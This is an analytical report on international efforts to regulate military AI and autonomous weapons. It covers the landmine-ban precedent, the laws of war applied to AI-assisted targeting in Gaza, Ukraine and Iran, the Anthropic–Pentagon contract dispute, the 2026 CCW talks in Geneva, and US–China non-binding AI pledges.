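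Most members stayed in the treaty, Lebanon has joined, and 162 countries now belong. The threat from Russia seems to have driven the five withdrawals, since all five countries border Russia and had condemned Russian mines in Ukraine. But Norway also borders Russia and did not leave, so such a threat does not always lead to withdrawal.

### Copying the method for AI weapons

Some governments and many campaigners want to move talks on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action, out of the CCW in the same way. This approach appeals to them partly because it can be fast. Axworthy's invitation led to a signed landmine treaty in 14 months, and no great power could veto it.

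The landmine ban also offers a workable definition of autonomous weapons. A mine is a very simple autonomous weapon, because nobody decides at the moment of the explosion whom it will kill. The treaty bans mines that the victim sets off but allows those that a watching soldier detonates by remote control, so it distinguishes weapons by whether a human makes the decision, regardless of how sophisticated they are. In 2015 the Russian engineers behind the POM-3 mine claimed that its sensor could tell soldiers from civilians by their footsteps, but the treaty would ban it even if that were true. A ban on autonomous weapons that target people could use the same test and avoid an argument over how accurate the software is.

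Supporters can also argue that a ban would affect companies and allies even if the great powers refused to join. A European country that joined might refuse to host prohibited American systems or supply parts for them. This is plausible, but the financial pressure would probably be weaker than it was with mines. Textron could close one small product line, whereas the software in an autonomous weapon has much in common with products that AI companies sell to everyone. Google promised in 2018 not to build AI for weapons, but dropped the promise in February 2025.

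The main reason to doubt that a ban on military AI would hold is that five democracies with good records on the laws of war left the ban on anti-personnel mines in 2025. Some of their own generals had called those mines unnecessary. Military AI is likely to be far more useful, since it can find targets faster than people can and guide a drone after the enemy has jammed its radio link. Countries that fear a larger neighbour have the most to gain from it, because it lets them fight with fewer soldiers. Having refused to give up mines, they are unlikely to give up military AI. A ban might still hold among states that face no such threat, but they are not the states most likely to use the weapons.

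Breaches would also be harder to find. The landmine campaign has no inspectors and relies on public information, which works because mines leave injured people and physical remains. Markings on some POM-3 mines in Ukraine show that Russia made them as recently as 2021. A drone's wreckage, however, may not show whether a person or a program chose its target.

A weaker rule that the great powers accept could therefore restrain them more than a complete ban that they reject. For example, Pete Hegseth lifted the limits on landmines in a Pentagon memo signed on 2 December 2025 (Department of War, 2025). He called mines a "force multiplier" and gave no weight to the Mine Ban Treaty, but he ordered American forces to obey the CCW protocol of 1996 and went beyond it by requiring every mine to destroy itself within 30 days. Russia is bound by the same protocol but has mined vast areas of Ukraine.

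## The laws of war and AI-assisted targeting

The countries that left the landmine ban must still obey older rules on how an army may attack, and so must the United States, Russia and China. These laws of war are not written for any particular technology. They govern whom commanders may attack and how carefully they must check a target, whether a scout or a computer program found it.

### The rules on attack

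The fullest written version of the rules is Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions of 1949. Four of its duties matter most for AI:

- **Distinction.** Attackers may aim only at fighters and military objects. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting.
- **Proportionality.** Attackers must not strike even a lawful target if they expect the harm to civilians to be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage.
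- **Precautions.** Under Article 57, those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose methods that limit civilian harm, and call off the attack if the target turns out to be civilian.
- **Weapons review.** Under Article 36, a state that develops or acquires a new weapon must determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances.

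If attackers doubt whether an army is using a school, Article 52 tells them to presume that it is not.

Under Article 36, each state reviews its own weapons and does not have to publish the result. The procedure also suits AI poorly. A rifle stays the same after its review, but engineers can retrain a model every month, and a model that works in open desert may fail in a city. Lawyers disagree about whether Article 36 covers software that only suggests targets.

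China joined Additional Protocol I in 1983 and the Soviet Union in 1989. The United States signed it in 1977, but President Reagan decided in 1987 not to seek ratification, mainly because he thought it gave legal protection to terrorists. American officials accept much of it as customary international law.

| Duty | United States | Russia | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinction | Custom | Treaty | Treaty |
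| Proportionality | Custom | Treaty | Treaty |
| Precautions | Custom, with disputes over details | Treaty | Treaty |
| Weapons review | Its own policy since 1974 | Treaty | Treaty |

American military lawyers long denied that customary law required commanders to treat people and objects as protected in cases of doubt. But a July 2023 revision of the Pentagon's law of war manual told commanders to do so unless the available information indicated otherwise.

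The law therefore covers AI targeting and binds all three powers. The means of detecting violations are much weaker. Additional Protocol I created a fact-finding commission, but it can investigate only with the consent of the states concerned. The Soviet Union gave its consent in advance, and Russia withdrew it in 2019. The United States and China never gave theirs.

### A thousand targets at twenty seconds each

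Suppose software nominates 1,000 people as enemy fighters and is wrong about 10 per cent of them, so the list includes 100 civilians. One officer has 20 seconds to check each name and finishes the list in about five and a half hours. In that time per name, the officer might notice that a photograph shows a child, but could not find out whether a suspicious phone had changed hands. If the officer catches one error in five, 80 civilians remain on the list.

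The duty to take feasible precautions requires the officer to look at the intelligence behind each target nomination and to reject or return any that remain doubtful. An officer who approves whatever the software suggests has not verified anything. But the law sets no minimum review time or maximum error rate, and the time needed depends on the target. Twenty seconds may be enough to verify a rocket launcher that is firing, but it is far too little to establish that a man asleep at home is a lawful target.

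More responsibility falls on the commander, who chose the 20-second check and knows, or could learn from a sample, how often the software is wrong. If a ten-minute check caught four out of five errors, it would leave 20 civilians on the list instead of 80. Checking all 1,000 names this way would take 167 hours, which 21 officers could cover in one eight-hour shift. A large army could hardly call that infeasible unless the targets were about to escape or attack.

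Most of the civilian deaths would occur even if the software made no errors. If each strike hits a home with three bystanders, the 900 correct strikes kill 2,700 civilians and the 100 mistaken ones kill 400, including the people wrongly named. The death toll depends more on how many bystanders a commander is willing to accept, which is a question of proportionality.

Even if an investigator proves that everyone inside a destroyed house was a civilian, the strike may still have been lawful, because the law judges attackers by the information reasonably available to them at the time. The officer may have made an honest mistake after a proper check, or aimed at a fighter who had just left. To rule out these possibilities, the investigator would need to know the software's output, how long the officer spent reviewing it and the estimate of bystanders, all of which the attacking army keeps secret.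 A pattern across hundreds of strikes is better evidence of a careless system, but a criminal court must still connect a particular death to what a particular person knew.

### Israel's target lists in Gaza

The figures of 10 per cent and 20 seconds come from allegations about Israel, an American ally that fought in Gaza largely with American bombs. In April 2024 the magazine +972 published interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers about a system called Lavender. They said Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, that the army knew it was wrong about 10 per cent of the time, and that officers often spent about 20 seconds on a name, mainly to confirm that it belonged to a man. They also said that early in the war the army accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths to kill one junior militant.

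The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently. It has confirmed using another system, the Gospel, and said on its website in November 2023 that the Gospel helped it produce targets quickly. After *The New York Times* reported in December 2024 that officers had received authority to risk up to 20 civilians in a strike, the military acknowledged it had loosened its rules after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, but said it had followed the law.

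Israel has confirmed that software helps it generate targets, but it has not confirmed the alleged error rate or 20-second checks. Several officers gave consistent accounts of both, which makes the allegations credible, but outsiders don't have the target files needed to test them.

### Drones over Ukraine

Russia and Ukraine both use drones that can finish an attack without an operator steering them. Typically an operator picks a target on a screen, and software steers the drone over the last few hundred metres, so jamming the radio link no longer stops the attack. Manufacturers advertise the feature, and soldiers on both sides have described it. Because a person chooses the target, such a drone is not an autonomous weapon in the usual sense.

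Evidence for drones that choose their own targets is thinner. In June 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence said that a Russian drone called the V2U could use AI to search for and select targets, and published details of the computer it had found inside one. The claim comes from Russia's enemy in the war, and the computer indicates what the drone might be able to do but doesn't establish what it did on a given flight. A Ukrainian drone developer told Air Force Times in 2026 that automatic targeting found fewer than half of the targets, because the rest were camouflaged.

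### American targeting in the Iran war

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that they hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month, with the help of the Maven Smart System, a platform from the American company Palantir that combines intelligence and suggests targets. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands American forces in the region, confirmed in March that they were using "a variety of advanced AI tools" (Arms Control Association, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*). He did not identify any system, DefenseScoop noted, but he said that humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot.

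News organisations have also reported that the military used Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, in Iran and in the capture of Nicolás Maduro. An appeals court order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) confirms in more general terms that the Pentagon began using Claude in connection with military operations in 2024.

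On the first day of the war, American missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN mission counted 157 deaths (EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026)). The school's block also contained buildings used by the navy of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, which Just Security considers a lawful target. According to The New York Times (2026), a preliminary military investigation found that the school had once been part of the base and that officers had set the coordinates using outdated data. CNN's sources said officials had ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, for the sake of "expediency", although the targeting software displayed alerts (The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026)).

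AI's role in the strike is still disputed. Bloomberg reported in September that Maven had recommended the school as a target. According to a summary in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review told Bloomberg that overreliance on AI had contributed, along with old satellite images and staffing cuts. The sources for an earlier article, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), blamed people. Both accounts could be true, because a program can pass on an outdated database entry and an officer can then approve it.

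Maven's accuracy is also uncertain. According to Air Force Times, Pentagon data published in 2024 showed that it identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. It may well have improved since.

On either account, the duty to verify the target belonged to people. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argued that using outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. Some targeting experts have since proposed automatically comparing target lists with public services such as Google Maps, according to The Decoder. Their proposal supports this view, because it is hard to claim that such a simple check was not feasible before the strike.

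### Who has answered for mistakes

President Trump said on 7 March, without giving evidence, that Iran itself had hit the school. The next day, the research group Bellingcat said it had authenticated a video of a Tomahawk missile striking next to the school (ProPublica). Outsiders could identify the attacker because Iran has no Tomahawks, but only the Pentagon knows what its officers checked. In July, American lawmakers demanded that the Pentagon release its findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The findings were still unpublished in late October. *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (The Yeshiva World, 2026) reports that by September, Central Command had tightened its procedures and begun using more AI to verify intelligence, but the military had not officially accepted responsibility.

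The UN mission found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. A war crime is harder to prove than a breach of the duty to take precautions. A state breaks the law if its forces fail to make feasible checks, but a court normally needs proof of intent, or on some views recklessness, to convict an individual. Software makes either harder to prove, because an officer can say that he trusted a system his superiors had approved.

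Earlier strikes with no known role for AI ended in much the same way. American forces killed at least 42 people at a hospital in Afghanistan in 2015 and ten civilians in Kabul in 2021. According to Lawfare, the United States called the first a "tragic incident" and the second a "tragic mistake". The military disciplined 16 people over the hospital strike and nobody over Kabul, and prosecutors charged no one in either case. Israel dismissed two officers after its forces killed seven aid workers in April 2024. The International Criminal Court has issued warrants for senior Russian commanders over strikes on Ukraine's power grid, but all remain free. No court appears to have convicted anyone over an AI-assisted strike.

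### Limits from a directive and from suppliers

Some of the more specific limits on military AI come from outside international law. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, requires autonomous weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but does not require a person to approve each shot. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use, though the deputy secretary can waive the review if the military need is urgent. Any defence secretary can rewrite the directive, and no foreign government can complain of a breach.

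Companies have set limits too. In September 2025 Microsoft cut off some of its services to an Israeli military unit after *The Guardian* reported that the unit was using them to store Palestinians' phone calls.

The largest such dispute began over Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. Anthropic allowed Claude to be used for purposes including foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but its terms prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare". In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked it to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing and that surveillance law had not anticipated AI. At a meeting on 24 February, Defense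 Secretary Pete Hegseth called the concerns "understandable" but gave the company three days to agree. Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that he was designating it a "supply chain risk", a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage military systems.

The Pentagon argues that elected leaders and their appointees, rather than a supplier, should decide how the armed forces fight. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for it, said Anthropic had suggested that officers call the company for permission if they needed an exception during an operation. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that letting a supplier retain control over lawful uses creates uncertainty in a critical system. Anthropic answered that it had never objected to a particular operation and had offered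 to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Its limits were also purely contractual, and the court found that the company could not enforce them technically, see how the military used Claude or switch it off.

The courts have split. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its criticism, though she accepted that the Pentagon was free to choose its suppliers. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington reviewed a designation under a different statute and held, two to one, that the Pentagon had "ample support" for excluding Claude from its systems (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026)). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in November. Morse expects the court to grant the request (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive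 Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026)).

The contract restricted something that no treaty specifically restricts, but the Pentagon had other suppliers. By June it had moved about two-thirds of its Anthropic-based infrastructure elsewhere, according to MeriTalk. Terms like Anthropic's would constrain the Pentagon only if every leading developer insisted on them.

### The right to life in war

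The Human Rights Committee addressed autonomous weapons in 2018, in a general comment on Article 6 of the Covenant, which protects the right to life. It warned that weapons "lacking in human compassion and judgement" raise difficult questions, including who is legally responsible for their use. The Committee said states should not develop or use them, in war or peace, unless they have established that their use complies with Article 6 and other international law.

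Under the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, governments can't suspend the right to life in an emergency, but in war an attack that complies with the laws of war does not normally violate it. In its general comment on the right to life, the Human Rights Committee also expects states to investigate suspected unlawful killings after an attack, and generally to disclose how they identify targets and the legal basis for particular attacks. Those disclosures would supply much of the evidence missing in Gaza and Minab. But the comment is not binding, the United States denies that the Covenant governs its operations abroad, and China has not ratified it. Russia has ratified it but has shown no sign of publishing such information about Ukraine.

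### Is existing law enough?

American officials have long argued that the laws of war already apply to every weapon, including those that use AI. They say the people who use a weapon, not the machine, make the legal judgements and remain responsible for the result. They add that better sensors and software can spare civilians, so a ban might outlaw the more humane weapon. Russia also considers existing law sufficient and wants each state to decide for itself how humans should control its weapons.

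The International Committee of the Red Cross, the guardian of the laws of war, has called since 2021 for new binding rules. These would ban autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot adequately predict, and those designed to attack people. They would restrict the targets of other autonomous weapons and the area and duration of their use, and require human supervision. The committee mainly argues that the rules on proportionality and precautions require commanders to judge each attack, which they cannot do without knowing roughly what a weapon will hit, where and when. Governments also disagree about how much control the existing rules require, so each army can set its own standard.

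Minab fits the American and Russian view better. The existing duty to verify targets would have protected the school if officers had carried it out, and they might not have followed a newer rule any more faithfully. The allegations from Gaza favour clearer rules, because an army that spends 20 seconds on each name can claim that nothing more was feasible, and no text sets a minimum time. However, the Red Cross's proposed bans concern weapons that select and attack targets by themselves. Maven and Lavender only make suggestions to an officer, so a government could accept all of these bans and still approve a list of 1,000 names in an afternoon.

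## The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons

Since 2014, governments have been discussing in Geneva whether autonomous weapons need rules beyond the existing laws of war. They meet under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), whose members restricted landmines in 1996 but would not ban them. At the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, held from 16 to 21 November 2026, most members wanted to start negotiating a binding protocol. They settled for a decision to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028, and left open whether it will be legally binding.

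### Thirteen years of meetings

The 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) restricts weapons through protocols rather than in its main text. States add a protocol for each type of weapon they want to limit, and a protocol binds only the states that accept it. The five so far cover subjects such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers.

Diplomats first met informally on autonomous weapons in May 2014, and two years later the members set up an expert group open to all of them. In November 2018 they agreed to continue the talks "with no clear objective" and with less time for decisions, according to a campaigners' press release republished in the Future of Life Institute's *Handful of Countries* (2018). In 2019 they adopted eleven guiding principles, including that humans remain responsible for the use of a weapon. The Sixth Review Conference, in December 2021, failed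 to agree on rules after opposition, notably from Russia and the United States (Amnesty International UK's *Geneva*).

In 2023 the members told the group to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". An element here is a passage that could later go into some kind of agreement. The Netherlands chaired the work and kept revising a single draft. In September 2025 Brazil told the group, on behalf of 42 countries, that the draft was a sufficient basis for negotiations (Automated Decision Research, *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026). By August 2026, 66 of the CCW's 128 parties had said they were ready to negotiate on it, according to the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2026). This majority can't open negotiations on its own because the CCW decides by consensus.

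### How one state can stop a meeting

Under the consensus rule, a decision passes only if no party objects. The convention requires states to adopt new protocols the same way they adopted the convention itself, which was by consensus in 1980. Members also apply the rule to agendas and timetables. Yvette Issar of the Quaker United Nations Office, quoted in Løvold's *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* (2026), argues that consensus has shifted "from an aspiration to a requirement without which action is impossible".

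The consensus rule helps keep the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel in the CCW and its talks, because nobody can outvote them there. But it also lets any member block an agreement, and members have adopted no new protocol since 2003. Their best precedent for autonomous weapons is the 1995 ban on blinding lasers, which they agreed before any army had used such lasers in war and which now has 111 parties. The precedent is limited, though, because many generals want autonomous drones and few thought they needed blinding lasers.

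Russia has also used the consensus rule to disrupt the meetings themselves. In 2024 it refused to confirm the rules of procedure unless the meeting restricted observers, so delegates met informally (Reaching Critical Will, *CCW meeting made informal due to Russia's objections to civil society*, 2024). The 2025 meeting skipped its general debate and lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*.

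In the week before the 2026 conference, two smaller CCW meetings ended without adopting their agendas. Russia wanted observers to speak only at the end of the day and "in a non-politicised manner", and wanted the whole segment stopped if any party complained. Russia was targeting the EU, an observer that had used its speaking time to condemn the invasion of Ukraine. Ireland called the condition "a prospective veto" over what observers could say, and the United States also objected, Løvold reports. The dispute continued at the Review Conference, which never adopted its agenda or rules of procedure.

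### The expert text of September 2026

The expert group finished its work in September. On the last day, three diplomats doubted that it would agree on anything because of opposition from the United States and Russia, Le Poidevin reported for Reuters. The group nevertheless adopted its report by consensus on 4 September, according to a United Nations transcript of its chair's remarks to a later preparatory meeting. Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) described the report as a first step towards talks on a possible treaty.

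The text defines a lethal autonomous weapon system as a weapon combined with technological components that can identify, select and attack targets without an operator's intervention, and can kill. It excludes cases where the people planning or carrying out an attack choose the specific target and the timing. The definition would cover a drone that searches an area and picks its own target, but not programs such as Maven and Lavender, or the drones over Ukraine that only steer themselves to a target an operator has picked.

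The most detailed account of the text and of the conference's final document is in 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report. As measures for complying with the laws of war, the expert text lists these:

- keeping the weapon under a responsible human chain of command
- setting appropriate limits on the scale of the operation, the types of target, the duration and the area
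- making it possible to stop or disable the weapon where feasible
- guarding against bias in data and AI models, and against automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine's output too readily.

The text also says that responsibility for using a weapon cannot pass to a machine.

The text contains no new prohibition. In a working paper, the International Committee of the Red Cross said that the experts had not agreed on the substance of any prohibitions or restrictions and had only confirmed general principles. The text omits both bans the Red Cross has called for, although the one on unpredictable weapons had wide support. Early in 2026, some participants had already complained that agreed language on predictability, traceability and reliability had been cut from the draft (Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*). Løvold (2026) reports in *Cross-regional group of seven moves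 to launch AI weapons treaty talks* that American and Russian delegates deleted or weakened further provisions in September.

A government that already says it obeys the laws of war could accept every paragraph of the text without cancelling a weapon. The text still has some value, because all three great powers let it pass and its limits on area and duration are more specific than anything in Additional Protocol I. If an army sent drones over a whole province for days with no means of recalling them, critics could now compare that with an agreed description of good practice.

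### What governments want

In a working paper of 4 November, the United States argued for a non-binding document, which governments could revise as technology changes and apply without waiting for ratification. It repeated its argument that autonomy can spare civilians, and added that nobody has shown a need for new legal limits. It proposed to finish a first version of the document by the end of 2029 and report to the next review conference in 2031.

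Russia also prefers voluntary guidelines, and would rather hold open-ended discussions than negotiate. It has resisted any distinction between acceptable and unacceptable autonomous weapons.

In April 2018 China said it supported a new protocol banning the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, but it did not propose to ban their development or production. In a position paper that month, China listed five characteristics of such weapons: they are lethal, operate without human control throughout the task, can't be stopped once started, kill regardless of conditions or targets, and learn in ways that exceed human expectations. Hardly any army would want a weapon that it couldn't switch off and that killed indiscriminately, and the laws of war already forbid indiscriminate attacks. A ban limited to weapons with all five characteristics would leave China free to use nearly anything it is likely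 to build.

In 2022 China proposed prohibiting "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and regulating "acceptable" ones, which humans can suspend at any time. Many treaty supporters favour a similar two-part structure, but with a much broader ban. Elsa Kania, an American scholar of the Chinese armed forces, called China's approach strategic ambiguity. It allows China to present itself as a supporter of a ban while giving up very little.

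India considers a binding treaty premature and wants to keep the subject in the CCW. It has warned against stigmatising a technology with civilian uses. Israel argues that existing law is enough and that autonomy can make attacks more precise. CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) listed Israel, the United States and Russia among the countries whose opposition had weakened the November outcome.

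Ukraine abstained on the General Assembly's 2024 resolution, as did Poland, Romania and the Baltic states. Ukraine is fighting a larger army, and autonomy helps it make up for a shortage of soldiers. Ukrainians are also among the most likely victims of autonomous weapons, and Løvold mentions reports linking civilian deaths in Ukraine to the use of these weapons.

By campaigners' count, 130 countries now support a treaty. Many of them have small armed forces and expect to face these weapons rather than own them. Seven (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) proposed 25 days of negotiation in 2027 and a draft protocol by the end of that year. They argued that negotiators should settle the remaining disagreements instead of repeating the discussion. In ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer,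 argued for haste because "technology is moving faster than diplomacy."

### Votes in the General Assembly

The General Assembly has voted on autonomous weapons every year since 2023. Its First Committee, where all UN members can vote on disarmament resolutions before the full Assembly does, recorded these results:

| Year | For–against–abstaining | What the resolution did | United States | Russia | China |
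|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164–5–8 | Asked the Secretary-General to report on states' views | For | Against | Abstained |
| 2024 | 161–3–13 | Set up consultations in New York | For | Against | For |
| 2025 | 156–5–8 | Urged the CCW to complete its elements | Against | Against | Abstained |
| 2026 | 163–5–9 | Called on the CCW to start negotiations | Against | Against | Abstained |

The 2025 text asked the CCW to finish the elements "with a view to future negotiation" (Stop Killer Robots, 2025). The 2026 text, which passed the committee on 29 October, called on the CCW to "advance to negotiations". Support recovered even though the request was stronger. Belarus, Israel and North Korea joined Russia and the United States in voting against the 2026 text.

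The requests grew more demanding over the four years, which may explain some of the American change, but a change of president probably explains more. In 2025 the United States also switched from yes to no on a separate resolution about military AI that only proposed an exchange of views. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, the United States objected that the text risked "creating a global governance" regime.

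None of these resolutions binds anyone. India voted against the first and abstained on the second.

### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

On 23 October Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador due to chair the relevant committee, circulated a draft mandate to negotiate a protocol. It allowed fifteen days of talks in each of the next two years and required a draft protocol by 2028 (Løvold, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, 2026). A clear majority supported the mandate early in the conference.

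The final sessions took place behind closed doors. The fullest account of them, *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, by Magnus Løvold (2026), comes from a newsletter published by Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, and some of it is second-hand. The official final document confirms the outcome but does not name the states that objected. On Løvold's account, every operative part of the draft was in square brackets, the sign of disagreement, by Thursday evening. The wording then changed as follows:

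| Time | Wording | What the change removed |
|---|---|---|
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" to "specify" and "codify" existing law | The expectation of new rules, which would follow only "where appropriate" |
| Friday night | An instrument with binding and non-binding provisions and "the presumption of a protocol" | The certainty that the result would be a treaty |
| Later that night | An instrument with "binding and non-binding elements" | The presumption of a protocol |
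| About 2:00 on Saturday | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" | Any assurance of binding content |
| By 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" | The commitment to negotiate and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions |

Most of the earlier changes were concessions by the majority, intended to win over both Russia and the United States. The last ones addressed Russian objections. Russia reportedly rejected the word "negotiate" as well as "prohibitions and restrictions". The head of its delegation reportedly said that Moscow had not authorised him to accept any negotiations, which may have been true or a bargaining tactic.

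Dropping the word "protocol" mattered most for the legal status of the result. A CCW protocol is a treaty, whereas an "instrument" can be a treaty or a set of guidelines. In 2002, for example, the CCW's members agreed to negotiate an "instrument" on unexploded munitions, and a year later they adopted a binding protocol.

"Elaborate" is weaker than "negotiate" in this setting, but the verb has little fixed legal meaning. In 2019, at Russia's suggestion, the General Assembly set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the Assembly adopted the treaty in 2024. Unlike the Geneva group, though, that committee knew it was writing a convention. A mandate to "negotiate" would not have taken away Russia's veto, since it obliges nobody to agree, but it would have made it harder to spend each session arguing about whether to have a treaty at all.

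With "prohibitions and restrictions" removed, the experts can fulfil their mandate without limiting any weapon. They are to set out which rules of the laws of war apply to autonomous weapons and how to implement them, and to consider whether those rules need codifying or developing. Their 2028 report must recommend what legal form the instrument should take, including whether members should adopt it as a binding protocol. The experts adopt that report by consensus too, so a single state can block the recommendation before the members consider it.

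Løvold's conclusion that Russia and the United States got what they wanted is right about the veto but overstates the success of the American proposal, which asked for an explicitly non-binding document and a deadline of 2031. The group must instead write the instrument itself, not just its elements, in two years. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" but conceded that it could look like too little. António Guterres, the Secretary-General, had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026. The Red Cross called the outcome a missed opportunity. In the same week, Trump and Xi issued a statement on AI that was also not binding.

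### Where the talks could go next

The expert group will meet in Geneva on 1–5 March and from 30 August to 3 September 2027, at an estimated total cost of $348,700. If supporters of a treaty stay in the CCW, they keep the great powers in the negotiations and can try to restore the ban on unpredictable weapons, but they will need Russian and American consent for every line of the text. Even if they succeed, the protocol would bind only the states that ratified it, and the CCW has no inspectors who could check a drone's software.

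The General Assembly could instead convene negotiations under rules that allow voting. The Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates exports of conventional weapons, shows how this can work. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked it at a conference that required consensus. Its supporters took the same text to the General Assembly, which adopted it days later by 154 votes to 3. The United States voted in favour and signed the treaty but never ratified it, and in 2019 Trump announced that it would not join. Russia abstained and has not joined. China also abstained, but joined in 2020.

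The resolution that received 163 votes in October 2026 asked for negotiations on autonomous weapons inside the CCW, so the vote does not show that enough governments would support negotiations outside it. Japan, for example, told the UN in 2024 that it wanted effective rules rather than binding ones, and that countries with advanced technology had to take part. Governments like Japan's may prefer to wait for the 2028 report before bypassing the CCW's consensus rule.

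A smaller group of states could also write its own treaty, as happened with landmines and cluster munitions. Grete Herlofson, secretary-general of the Norwegian Red Cross, urged Norway and others before the conference to prepare a "parallel process". This would be the quickest route to a strict ban, but no great power has joined those earlier treaties, and some members have since left.

The choice of forum probably makes little difference to the United States and Russia, since both oppose binding rules anywhere. It may matter more to China, which says it wants a protocol and abstains where the other two vote no. Negotiating a treaty through the General Assembly would test that claim, because China could not rely on a Russian or American veto to stop the text from reaching a vote. Chinese negotiators would probably press for their five-part definition, and the treaty's supporters would have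 to decide how much of the ban to give up to get China to ratify.

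## Non-binding agreements on AI between the United States and China and at the United Nations

On 19 November 2026, while the Geneva conference was under way, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen. According to the American side, they agreed that humans must take part in major military decisions. The two governments had already agreed on human control of nuclear weapons in 2024, and in September 2026 they agreed to set up a dialogue and an incident channel. All of these are political commitments, so either side can drop them without breaking the law.

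### What the presidents agreed

Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The White House and China's foreign ministry published almost the same sentence, so the content is not in dispute. Both countries gave up little by making the pledge, because the United States, Britain and France had made a similar one in 2022 and there was no sign that China wanted to let software launch its missiles.

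The Lima pledge covers the decision to use nuclear weapons but not the information behind it. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. An officer who trusted a more persuasive AI system might pass such a warning on, leaving a president minutes to decide. This would still satisfy the pledge, because a human would have made the decision.

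American and Chinese officials discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024, but the Biden administration never held a second round. When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed that their governments would hold new talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The Chinese state broadcaster CCTV reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the first round that September, during trade talks in New York. According to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, the trade negotiators meet often and have a stable channel, but they will probably steer the dialogue towards trade matters such as export controls.

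Xi then made a state visit to Washington, after which both governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for AI incidents. Their accounts differ slightly. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) quotes the White House as promising the next exchange "by November 2026", while Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) places it in November. The White House also said both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but Xinhua continued to write "artificial intelligence".

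Neither government defined what counts as an incident. Berkowitz (2026) adds in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear what each side would have to tell the other.

There is no clear evidence that the November round took place. Bessent said on 10 November that the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue and that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). A week later the talks had yet to take place, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), and neither government had said who would staff the channel. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November, but Xinhua's report of the meeting mentions no round of the dialogue, and neither government appears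 to have announced one since. The two governments may regard the summit as the November round, or they may have missed the date they set.

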